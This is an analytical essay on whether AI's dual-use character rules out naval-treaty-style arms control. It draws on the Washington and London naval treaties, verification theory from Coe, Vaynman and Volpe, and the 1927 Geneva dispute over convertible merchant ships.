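# Does dual use make AI harder to limit by treaty than warships were?

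## The claim that AI cannot be limited as warships were

Between 1922 and 1936, the main naval powers agreed to arms control treaties that limited the tonnage of their fleets. Writers now look to these treaties, among other precedents, when they ask whether states could limit artificial intelligence (AI), and many conclude that states could not. A battleship was of little use to anyone but a navy, whereas AI is dual use, meaning that the same chips and models have both civilian and military applications.

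### What the naval treaties limited

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It mainly limited capital ships, defined as warships other than aircraft carriers that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches. In the official text from the British foreign ministry's treaty archive (FCDO, 1924), Article III required the five powers to abandon their capital-ship programmes, and Article IV capped the total tonnage of replacements at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan's cap was 315,000 tons, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history. The ratio between the United States, the British Empire and Japan was therefore 5 to 5 to 3, with France and Italy at about 1.7 each. After a ten-year pause in building, a navy could replace a battleship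 that was at least 20 years old with one of at most 35,000 tons.

Cruisers and submarines had no such total, so the navies competed in those instead. The publisher's summary of *Warships After London*, a Pen & Sword history of the period, describes a race to build long-range submarines and cruisers of the maximum permitted 10,000 tons, both of which France and Japan used to make up for their inferiority in capital ships. Negotiators tried to fix this in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Article 16 set tonnage totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines (National Library of New Zealand copy), and Article 1 extended the halt on new capital ships through 1936 (NavWeaps transcription, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

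The naval treaty system had no verification measures, and Japan used secrecy to build ships somewhat larger than the rules allowed. Robert Farley, who teaches security studies at the University of Kentucky, recounts this in 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race*. He also thinks the 1922 treaty benefited greatly because battleships are "easy to define and hard to hide". He is writing about East Asian navies and does not discuss AI, but if the sceptics are right, AI lacks both of these qualities.

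### Chips, training, weights and inference

To train a modern AI model, its developer runs data through thousands of specialised chips, typically graphics processing units, for weeks at a time. The processing power used in training, or the hardware that supplies it, is called compute. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 article by Lamberth and Scharre on which much of this debate draws, puts the growth in compute used for the leading models at ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022.

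Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Running the trained model to get an answer or an action is called inference, and each use takes far less compute than training did. The developer can also fine-tune the weights, which means training them a little further for a new purpose without repeating the original training.

Chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool, but a model's weights are a file. A rival could copy that file overnight, which was never possible with a battleship. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Meta tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA, but the model leaked onto the message board 4chan.

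### The argument and its proponents

Set out in full, the argument against a naval-style limit runs roughly as follows:

1. The naval treaties capped a thing that outsiders could see and measure, and a ceiling on that thing cost the civilian economy little.
2. AI has no comparable unit to count.
3. Civilian and military AI come out of the same chips, training methods and models.
4. So a state could not check that a rival was keeping to a military limit, and any limit that it could check would fall on civilian AI as well.
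5. Therefore states cannot limit AI as they limited warships.

This is a composite. Each of its proponents supplies some of the steps and leaves others out, and the differences matter.

*AI Dialogue with China*, which the American think tank R Street Institute published shortly before a 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, states the second step most plainly: "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." It gives two reasons. The number of parameters in a model (the numbers in the weights file) is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a research programme that broke a treaty would look the same as one that complied. The point about parameters is sound but narrow, because the proposals closest to a tonnage rule count training compute. The tonnage claim also fits poorly with R Street's own account of the Washington Treaty, in which the treaty failed despite its tonnage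 limits because Japan left in 1934 and built freely, while the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. R Street fears that an AI treaty would face hidden cheating as well as this kind of open exit, and its example of hidden cheating is the Soviet biological weapons programme after 1972.

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the think-tank report from which Lamberth and Scharre adapted their article, describes an older and broader group of sceptics. They hold that AI will be "exceptionally hard to control" because, unlike landmines or missiles, it is a general-purpose technology that developed in the civilian world. Lamberth and Scharre partly agree. They consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, but they think states could restrict some particular uses.

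The most categorical source for the third step is Dasdan (2025), who calls civilian and military AI research "completely inseparable" in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. He argues that because both use the same models, techniques and hardware, restricting one while permitting the other is "structurally impossible". The paper is a preliminary, single-author work written with AI assistance, and it provides no measurements to support this claim. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but never with ships. His stated subject is systems near or above human-level intelligence, yet his inseparability argument is against a rule that would forbid military AI and allow all other AI.

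Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the strongest version of this claim in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as something that inspectors could count and cap, since a single model can turn from legal drafting to phishing to protein design within one day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (A footnote discloses that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing these lines, and that the two authors edited it.) Yet the same article urges Washington to deny China advanced chips and the tools for making them, and calls these chokepoints real. If hardware is scarce and traceable enough for export controls, it is hard to see why a treaty could not in principle cap it. Dodge and Hochberg distinguish the two mostly on political grounds, because they expect China to sign a treaty and cheat,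 which would also be an objection to a treaty on battleships.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues against comparing AI to nuclear weapons because AI is a general-purpose technology, not itself a weapon, and needs no input as easy to withhold as plutonium, though chips come closest. It adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while AI's value rises gradually with performance, as an aircraft carrier's does. This contrast brings AI closer to warships, since a ratio such as 5 to 5 to 3 makes sense only for things whose value rises gradually.

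### Four claims inside "dual use"

These writers may mean any of four things when they object that AI is dual use, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Those who make this claim may mean that nobody can tell military uses of AI from civilian ones. Political scientists call the ease of telling them apart distinguishability, a term from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception*. Lamberth and Scharre explain that software makes this hard, because a "smart" weapon can look exactly like a "dumb" one of the same type. But military and civilian products can be distinguishable even when they have the same origin. The same shipyards could build battleships and cargo ships, and an observer could still tell them apart. To establish the claim for AI, somebody would have to measure how often an observer misclassifies the activity when given the signals a treaty could make available, such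 as power draw, chip counts and usage logs.

A separate worry is conversion speed, or how quickly a permitted civilian asset can become a prohibited one. An inspector's correct classification may be out of date the next day. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state could update its software once the inspectors had left, which is far quicker than building another missile or enrichment plant. The relevant evidence is how long the conversion takes compared with how long the other side needs to notice and respond. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a regime which detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the finished model provides information but no warning.

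Inspection also becomes riskier for the inspected country as a technology's integration grows, meaning the breadth of its use across the armed forces and the economy. Daley notes that a single cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of one training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and Washington asked for seven. Partly because of this disagreement, the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed inspectors. Inspection of AI depends on how much a given method reveals beyond what it is meant to check, which is a technical question, and also on how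 much extra disclosure a government will accept, which is not.

Finally, a limit may sacrifice civilian benefits. R Street warns of lasting harm to American prosperity if the United States restrains its AI firms, and Dasdan argues that commercial competition would keep driving development even if governments settled their military rivalry. Nuclear arms control was easier in this respect because nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to the AI Frontiers commentary. Even a limit that everyone could verify perfectly might sacrifice too much. Judging whether it would requires an estimate of what firms and the public would lose if a particular class of model arrived late or never.

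### Three things a treaty might limit

How much force these objections have depends on what the treaty is about, and here the proponents are often vague.

These arguments are close to decisive against a limit on AI as a whole. Lamberth and Scharre liken such a limit to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Nobody could say exactly what such a limit covered, and nearly every industry would have a reason to resist it.

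A treaty might instead restrict particular military uses. One candidate is the weapon that picks its own targets: *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025)

 paper on such weapons, gives the example of the Russian Lancet, a drone that reportedly uses AI to find its target before crashing into it and that has seen wide use in Ukraine. History counts against the sceptics here. Lamberth and Scharre recall that states before the Second World War regulated submarines, aircraft and poison gas, all of them applications of general-purpose industrial technology. Several of those rules collapsed, but not because states were unable to define a submarine or to limit its civilian use. They collapsed because of how the weapons worked in war: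 a submarine that surfaced to give warning, as the law required, was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

A rule about use does not have to depend on reading software, either. States worried about swarms of small drones could ban all small armed drones, "smart" or "dumb", much as Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile and not only those with nuclear warheads. Such a ban would place almost no limits on civilian AI. This method fails when the use of AI can't be seen from outside, and Lamberth and Scharre give its role in nuclear command as an example.

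The remaining thing a treaty could limit is the development of the most capable models. Daley works through an example in which the United States and China must declare in advance, and allow monitoring of, any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on covered chips. His version gives warning without capping capability, but a treaty could also use compute to set a ceiling. Both rules would apply to a run because of its size, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones. In that respect, they resemble a limit on tonnage.

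The other difficulties remain, and some get worse. Inspectors now need access to clusters full of commercial and military secrets, and a ceiling would bind civilian developers directly. The measure can also become less reliable. Daley warns that extra computation at inference can add capabilities without a new training run, and that better algorithms can get more from a run that stays under the threshold.

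Two replies challenge the contrast with warships. One is that navies could arm merchant ships for war, so the naval treaties also had to deal with civilian assets of military value. The other is that the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 governs substances that industry uses in bulk, based on the purpose for which their owner holds them.

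## What comparative research finds about dual use and arms control

Both replies rest on the idea that civilian uses do not by themselves make a technology impossible to limit by treaty. Political scientists have tested a similar idea by comparing arms control efforts across many technologies. Their results largely support the idea, but their forecast for AI is pessimistic.

### Why states refuse inspection

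Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though an arms race is expensive and they should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. They argue that inspectors see too much. Someone who enters a military base to confirm that it holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect whatever it liked.

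They work this out in a model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. If the watching state has only its own intelligence services to rely on, a deal can hold only when

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W-V)-k$$

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that intelligence detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by not arming or fighting, which is also the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets if the other side punishes it, k is the cost of the programme, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward that a cheater risks losing, and the right side is what it hopes to gain. If a programme has a one in ten chance of success, better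 intelligence that raises τ from 20 to 90 per cent raises the cheater's chance of losing the reward from 28 to 91 per cent.

Dual use matters in this model because it lowers τ. When a weapon resembles a civilian product, intelligence services miss more, and the deal is more likely to fail. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspectors than cyber weapons of similar impact.

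If intelligence gathering is too weak to detect cheating, the states can add inspectors. Inspectors improve detection, but what they learn would also help the watching state in a war or an arms race. A treaty is therefore possible only if the least openness that would deter cheating is no more than the most that the inspected state can safely allow. If inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, some treaty would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

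The negotiations between the world wars fit this pattern well. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could find them and the Washington and London treaties needed no inspectors. The same governments discussed limits on armies and aircraft but reached no agreement. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because they could not verify where the civilian industry ended and military use began. Britain resisted inspection because inspectors would have discovered what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning its depleted stocks of war material.

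Inspectors may not have been able to separate military from civilian production even with full access. Coe and Vaynman point to the inspections that the victors imposed on Germany after the First World War, which British and French officials thought worked. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same inspections less favorably in the appendix to *Dual Use Deception*. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods, and one firm, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under the guise of railway work. This matters for AI because the model assumes that a state can always prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access.

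Iraq after the Gulf War shows how badly the trade-off can end. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the security office that had hidden the weapons and also guarded Saddam Hussein. He had some reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

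Inspection talks went better for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. In the first round, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, American negotiators asked for access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspection. The plant held much the same secrets as before, but the narrower inspection exposed fewer of them.

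### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe extend this argument from particular negotiations to technologies in general. A treaty needs more monitoring if a military technology is hard to distinguish from its civilian counterpart, and each inspection does more harm if the technology is highly integrated.

They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- **Physical characteristics.** A warship has a distinctive size and shape, whereas some lethal biological agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses.
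- **Development pathways.** Military and civilian versions may come from the same equipment and methods, or from different ones.
- **Deployment patterns.** A missile in an underground silo looks nothing like a space rocket on an open launch pad.
- **Conversion speed.** Slow conversion gives other states time to notice.

Conversion speed, a separate worry in the debate about AI, is thus one part of distinguishability in their scheme.

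Vaynman and Volpe judge how integrated a technology is by the range and variety of its uses and by its marginal cost, since cheap technologies spread more easily. They grade military and civilian integration separately. Armies use armoured vehicles widely, for example, but civilians have few uses for them. Chemical weapons are handled by small specialised units, while the chemical industry supplies much of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about protecting military secrets and then about commercial ones.

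Combining the two dimensions gives four predictions:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Best prospects: few obstacles to detection and little harm from inspection. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | Modest prospects: intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities. Example: nuclear technology |
| **High integration** | Modest prospects: national intelligence or restricted inspection. Example: maritime vessels | Worst prospects, a "dead zone": the treaty needs inspections that states will not accept. Example: cyber weapons |

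Nuclear technology shows that states can control a technology even when its civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and American intelligence analysts repeatedly complained about this in reports from the 1950s and 1960s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons nevertheless accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vaynman and Volpe argue that they did so because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but they were worried only about nuclear technology.

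Dasdan counts nuclear technology as separable because monitors can measure enrichment levels, and treats AI as different in kind. But inspectors have to enter the plant or install an instrument there to measure enrichment. From outside, civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were about as hard to tell apart as sceptics say they are for AI, so this kind of inseparability has not always prevented arms control.

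### The results for 24 technologies

To test the predictions, Vaynman and Volpe listed the weapons and weapon platforms that states have used since the industrial revolution, 24 technologies in all. Five of them changed enough over time to count as two cases each, making 29 episodes. For each episode they wrote a case study, graded distinguishability and integration as high or low, and looked at whether states reached an agreement, how they planned to check it and what had worried the negotiators. They weighed the attributes qualitatively, in context, without a formula to combine them. By their own grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it.

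Vaynman and Volpe include maritime vessels among the 16 episodes they code as easy to distinguish and highly integrated. Warships had heavy guns, armour and advanced propulsion, and shipyards built them to individual designs, whereas merchant ships came from simpler mass production. Inspectors in a shipyard could have learned a good deal about other naval and commercial vessels, but the parties did not need inspections because national intelligence was enough. This changes the usual contrast with AI, because ships were about as dual use as a technology can be. In their account, the naval limits were feasible because observers could recognise a warship.

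Chemicals are nearly the reverse. Vaynman and Volpe code their military and civilian uses as hard to distinguish, with low integration in the military and high integration in the civilian economy. The result was a treaty with intrusive inspections, though chemical companies pressed for limits on those inspections to protect trade secrets.

Five episodes fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement reached in these episodes is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol.

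### How rockets and satellites changed places

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed over time, because the governments involved stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but the space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites, so a rocket's location did not show what it was for. The United States asked to inspect both kinds of site, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

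Space launchers and military missiles then became less alike. Space launchers grew larger, kept their liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites, while the military moved its missiles into hardened silos. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed on limits with the Soviet Union.

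Coe and Vaynman explain this success differently, although Vaynman is an author of both accounts. They argue that the freeze failed and the first SALT agreement succeeded because satellite surveillance improved in between. The 1962 estimate gives some support to the distinguishability explanation, since it shows that American analysts could find the sites before they could tell the programmes apart. But silos help distinguish missiles only if someone can photograph them from above. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, and a treaty on AI would presumably also need both an observable difference and a means of detecting it.

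Satellites, by contrast, became harder to limit. Early in the space age they were rare, and military and civilian designs differed. According to an American report of 1966, it would be "extremely difficult" to conceal bombs in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned them without any provision for verification. During the 1970s, however, the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with other objects, and so could either repair a satellite or sabotage it. Satellites also became important to conventional forces and to commerce, so inspecting them would expose much more military and commercial information.

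Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that they would not use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could pose an unacceptable risk of disclosing information.

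Over the same period, these governments signed the second SALT agreement in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987, so bad relations cannot be the whole explanation. Officials gave verification as a reason in internal documents as well as in public. But the comparison does not rule out that a government used verification as a convenient objection because it wanted to keep its anti-satellite programme.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can therefore become easier or harder to tell apart within a decade. Missiles and space launchers diverged because their missions required different machines, not because anyone wanted to make a treaty easier. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) considers whether states could deliberately create such a separation for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. It suggests that highly specialised models might be somewhat easier to distinguish,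 and that safety measures built into a model could limit its offensive use. It also acknowledges that users can sometimes bypass those measures easily, in which case the model's apparent purpose reveals little about how it can be used.

### How much depends on the coding

Several of the codings are debatable, and with only 29 episodes, changing a few could alter the findings. Vaynman and Volpe code military and civilian fixed-wing aircraft as easy to distinguish for the whole period from 1903 to 2020. But Coe and Vaynman attribute the absence of air limits between the wars to the difficulty of separating civil from military aviation. If the interwar episode were coded as hard to distinguish, it would be much closer to the dead zone.

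Vaynman and Volpe give biotechnology since 1953 and chemicals the same grades: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. But they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals among the technologies that states can control through inspection. If chemicals were also in the dead zone, the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a striking exception to the theory, and if biotechnology were grouped with chemicals, the theory would need another explanation for why states never agreed to inspect it. Vaynman and Volpe justify their placement of chemicals by citing the narrow military role of chemical weapons, but they describe biological weapons in the same way. The grades alone therefore do not explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty does not.

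Vaynman and Volpe also accept a rather wide range of outcomes as consistent with their theory. They expect states to accept inspections of technologies that are hard to distinguish but little integrated. They count both nuclear technology, where states did accept inspections, and early rockets, where the Soviet Union refused them, as strong support. They also count motor vehicles, which fall in the dead zone, as strong support, although their table records no attempt to negotiate a limit on them. Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles have no agreements either, but they grade that evidence as neutral because other factors made arms control unattractive.

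The most important gap for the comparison with AI is in the entry on ships. The codebook requires a grade for conversion speed, but the entry supports its verdict only with physical features, construction and deployment. A footnote lists wartime conversions of merchant ships as exceptions. The naval case is therefore weakest on conversion speed, which worries many people about AI.

A larger collection of treaties might reduce the dependence on such judgements. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, a project at Uppsala University, includes a database of agreements since 1817, with a codebook and separate data on verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) used the database to sort 128 treaties by level of oversight. Nearly 40 per cent had none. States made 17 new agreements with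 independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability.

Their analysis came out of a two-day research sprint, and they do not explain how they assigned treaties to categories. One heading misstates 40 per cent of agreements as 40 per cent of "all regulated weapons". They also list SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, although the first SALT agreement relied on satellites. Most importantly, they did not code the treaties for dual use, so their figures cannot show whether civilian uses made verification harder. A treaty without oversight is also not always weak, although they imply that it is. The naval treaties and the Outer Space Treaty lacked inspectors because the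 parties trusted their own intelligence services to check compliance.

### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need to see inside a system. They think states would refuse because AI will be part of so many other military and commercial activities that even limited access could reveal something valuable. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which reviews nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements, lists on-site inspections and access to code and data centres among the methods that an AI agreement may require. Vaynman and Volpe's theory implies that states would reject much of that list.

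Vaynman and Volpe's claim about integration has held up so far. The Pentagon now uses an AI platform from Palantir to process intelligence for targeting, as Wan and colleagues describe. Vaynman and Volpe may even have been too optimistic about detection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear arms control, where trained experts can validate physical measurements independently. Researchers are trying to work out what neural networks compute internally, but their methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that all experts would accept, so an inspector with complete access to a model might still be unable to prove what it was for.

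AI is not one of the 24 technologies, so the forecast is an extrapolation. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately leave out components, technologies that improve other weapons, support systems and means of production. These categories include most of what an AI treaty might limit. In their appendix they quickly code some of the excluded examples and grade both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They do not count these as evidence for the dead zone, because states had little to gain from limiting such technologies.

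That is a good reason to exclude them, but it also weakens the forecast. People who propose an AI treaty believe that states would gain a great deal from restraint, but the data set has no case in which states badly wanted to limit a general enabling technology and its civilian uses prevented them. The closest case is probably nuclear technology, which Vaynman and Volpe define by the capacity to produce fissile material. States agreed to inspect that capacity, but the plants they inspected, unlike most computing clusters, were separate from the rest of the economy.

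The forecast also treats AI as a single technology, but the difficulty of inspection depends on which activity a treaty limits. Coe and Vaynman make this point with fissile material. A ban on producing it would require inspecting a few large plants that work slowly, whereas a ban on turning existing material into weapons would require inspecting many military bases, because that work is small in scale, quick and easy to disguise. Vaynman and Volpe's discussion of AI is mostly about military applications, which are closer to weaponisation. A limit on very large training runs would be closer to a production ban, if such runs need large, conspicuous sites.

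*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the theory to AI and concludes that arms control for "AI in general" is unlikely to succeed. This conclusion is not independent evidence, because the paper adopts the theory's two dimensions and its expectation that AI will score badly on both. The qualifier "in general" is apt because the research gives good reason to doubt a treaty that forbids military AI and leaves identical civilian AI alone, but provides much less evidence about limits on particular hardware or on the size of a training run.

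For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour rather than capabilities. Other states could then watch for the effects of an action without having to know what anyone had built. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach when it restricted the use of chemical and biological weapons in battle, which was easier to observe than their production. Vaynman and Volpe admit that this lets states respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for attacks with armed drones, where a penalty for the first attack could deter the next. A rule against software that chooses its own targets would be harder to enforce, since the wreckage may look the same whether a person or a program made the choice. A rule about behaviour also offers little protection if the first violation gives one side a decisive advantage.

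## What the naval record shows about convertible ships

One reply to the sceptics is that the powers capped their battle fleets in 1922 even though navies could arm merchant ships. Vaynman and Volpe mention these wartime conversions only in a footnote. The strength of the reply depends on what a converted ship could do and on whether convertibility hindered the negotiators, which it did at least twice.

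### Where the 1922 treaty drew the line

The negotiators could not separate warships from merchant ships by size. The liner Majestic, which entered service in 1922, was longer than any battleship in the world. They started with the ship's purpose. The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in the State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States series, defines a capital ship as "a vessel of war, not an aircraft carrier", and then adds thresholds for tonnage and guns, but no article says what makes a ship a vessel of war.

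Article XI of the Washington Naval Treaty limited warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons each. It exempted troop transports and other ships that helped the fleet without fighting, provided they had not been built specifically to fight or taken over by a government in peacetime for fighting purposes. A 16,000-ton liner could therefore carry troops to a colony without breaching the limit. If an admiralty had taken over the same liner in 1925 and armed it, that would, on a plain reading, have broken the treaty.

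For ships on the naval side of this line, the powers agreed to measure size by standard displacement, the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. They also had to tell one another when they laid the keel of a replacement battleship or carrier and give its length, beam and draught, but nobody had the right to inspect the ships.

Article XIV barred the powers from preparing merchant ships in peacetime for weapons that would turn them into warships, except that shipyards could stiffen their decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. A gun's recoil can damage an ordinary deck, so a ship with stiffened decks would need less work when war came. The limit was probably set at 6 inches partly because a gun crew could load a shell of that size, which weighed about 100 pounds, by hand. An 8-inch shell weighed around 250 pounds and needed machinery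 to lift it.

The rule placed no limit on the number, size or speed of merchant ships. It also applied only in peacetime, and under Article XXII a power at war could suspend most of the treaty until the fighting ended. So the powers were trying to stop anyone from starting the harder kinds of conversion work before a war, rather than to prevent conversion altogether.

The negotiators were much stricter about conversion in the other direction, and Article XIII forbade anyone to turn a scrapped ship back into a warship. Within six months, the owner of a surplus capital ship had to remove its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and radio, along with either its side armour and conning tower or its main engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. France and Italy could each keep two old battleships for training if they destroyed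 the conning towers. The negotiators evidently thought that an armoured hull was the part a rival could not quickly replace.

### Why the aircraft committee gave up

Convertibility was a much bigger problem for aircraft. A committee of experts from the five naval powers studied whether the Washington Conference could limit them, and Aviation Week (1922) printed its report that January. The experts concluded that it was not practicable to effectively limit the number or type of aircraft, military or commercial, except for airships. This was partly because a commercial aeroplane would have some military value however a treaty restricted its design. Limiting only air forces would leave countries with commercial aircraft they could use in war, while limiting all aircraft would hold back an industry that every government wanted to encourage.

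British officials were already reasoning this way before the committee reported. *Limiting War Weapons*, a press dispatch of December 1921 in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, gives their view that nations could not stop making chemicals in peacetime that had uses in war, and that commercial aeroplanes presented a similar difficulty. Submarines, they said, had no peaceful commercial use. This is essentially the modern argument about dual use, and Britain concluded from it that the conference should abolish submarines.

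The exception for airships suggests that civilian use was only part of the problem. Airships also had commercial uses, but they were rare and enormous and needed huge sheds, so a rival could have counted them. Aeroplanes were small and cheap, and a bomber differed from a mail plane mainly in what it carried. The experts who had to write a rule in 1921 did not find military aircraft easy to distinguish from civilian ones, although Vaynman and Volpe code them that way throughout the twentieth century.

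Dual use was only one of the committee's difficulties. The five powers also had no agreed way to compare air forces. Papers Past's *Air Forces* reports that, on the separate matter of how states could use aircraft in war, the experts found that five countries could not settle the rules among themselves and recommended a wider conference. That objection concerned which countries were represented, not civil aviation.

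From 1922 to 1926, the victors of the First World War allowed German firms to build civil aircraft but not military ones, and distinguished the two by performance. An aeroplane counted as military if it could exceed about 170 kilometres an hour, climb above 4,000 metres or lift more than about 600 kilograms. Inspectors could measure all of this. But airlines also wanted speed and lifting power, so the limits ruled out useful civil aircraft too, and several German manufacturers moved production abroad. Governments could impose such a rule on a defeated country, but they were unlikely to accept it for their own airlines.

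### The merchant fleet at Geneva in 1927

Merchant ships themselves became an issue five years later. The powers had set no limit on total cruiser tonnage, and President Coolidge called a conference to set one. Britain, Japan and the United States met at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August 1927, according to the U.S. State Department's *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. They did not reach an agreement.

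Britain wanted many cruisers to protect its trade routes, most of them small ships with 6-inch guns. Bower (1928) explained why in a letter to the Spectator magazine: a cruiser with 8-inch guns cost about two million pounds, and one with 6-inch guns cost less than half as much. The United States had few overseas bases and preferred large cruisers with 8-inch guns and a long range. Hugh Gibson, who led the American delegation, told reporters that the 7,500-ton cruisers on offer would give his country "a woolly-lamb fleet, a kitten fleet", as Time's *International Cruiser Crux* reported.

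The American negotiators also argued that limiting cruisers to 6-inch guns would leave Britain well ahead at sea, even if the two countries had equal tonnage under the treaty. Britain had by far the larger fleet of fast liners and could arm them with 6-inch guns in wartime, so each liner would carry guns as heavy as a cruiser's. Article XIV supported this argument because it let shipyards stiffen liners' decks for guns of that size. The American trade press took up the argument too. Marine Review published *Naval Parity Is Impossible Without a Merchant Marine* (1927) in the month the conference collapsed.

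British naval men thought the idea of converting merchant ships into an armed fleet was nonsense. Lord Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland and represented New Zealand at Geneva, called it "a landsman's idea". In remarks preserved in Papers Past, he described an armed liner as a large target, as fragile as an eggshell, with awkwardly placed guns, exposed machinery and a reserve crew. He said any properly built cruiser could take on an unlimited number of them. Bower accepted that merchant ships would be useful in war as patrol ships, transports and supply ships, but said they would make "defective and inefficient cruisers".

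Gibson then tried to use Jellicoe's words against the British. Jellicoe replied that he had been writing only about Germany's raiders in the First World War, which in his view were disguised warships. The raiders had hidden their guns and torpedoes so well that boarding officers missed them, according to another report in Papers Past. British armed merchantmen, by contrast, existed to defend trade. The distinction was convenient for Britain, but it had some merit, because a raider benefited from looking like a merchant ship, while a liner on convoy duty had to stand and fight.

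Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. Britain wanted small cruisers to save money, so it suited Jellicoe to dismiss the liners. The United States wanted large cruisers for the Pacific, and liners with 6-inch guns gave it a respectable reason to oppose small ones. Its delegates also worried about Britain's existing fleet. Admiral Hilary Jones, the American expert, conceded during the talks that Britain was already much stronger in fairly new cruisers, according to Papers Past's *Disarmament Conference*.

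It is therefore hard to say how much the merchant fleet contributed to the failure. A U.S. Naval Institute history of the naval conferences does not mention merchant ships and attributes the failure to delegations that misjudged one another's priorities, to bad temper and to leaders who would not risk their prestige on a deal.

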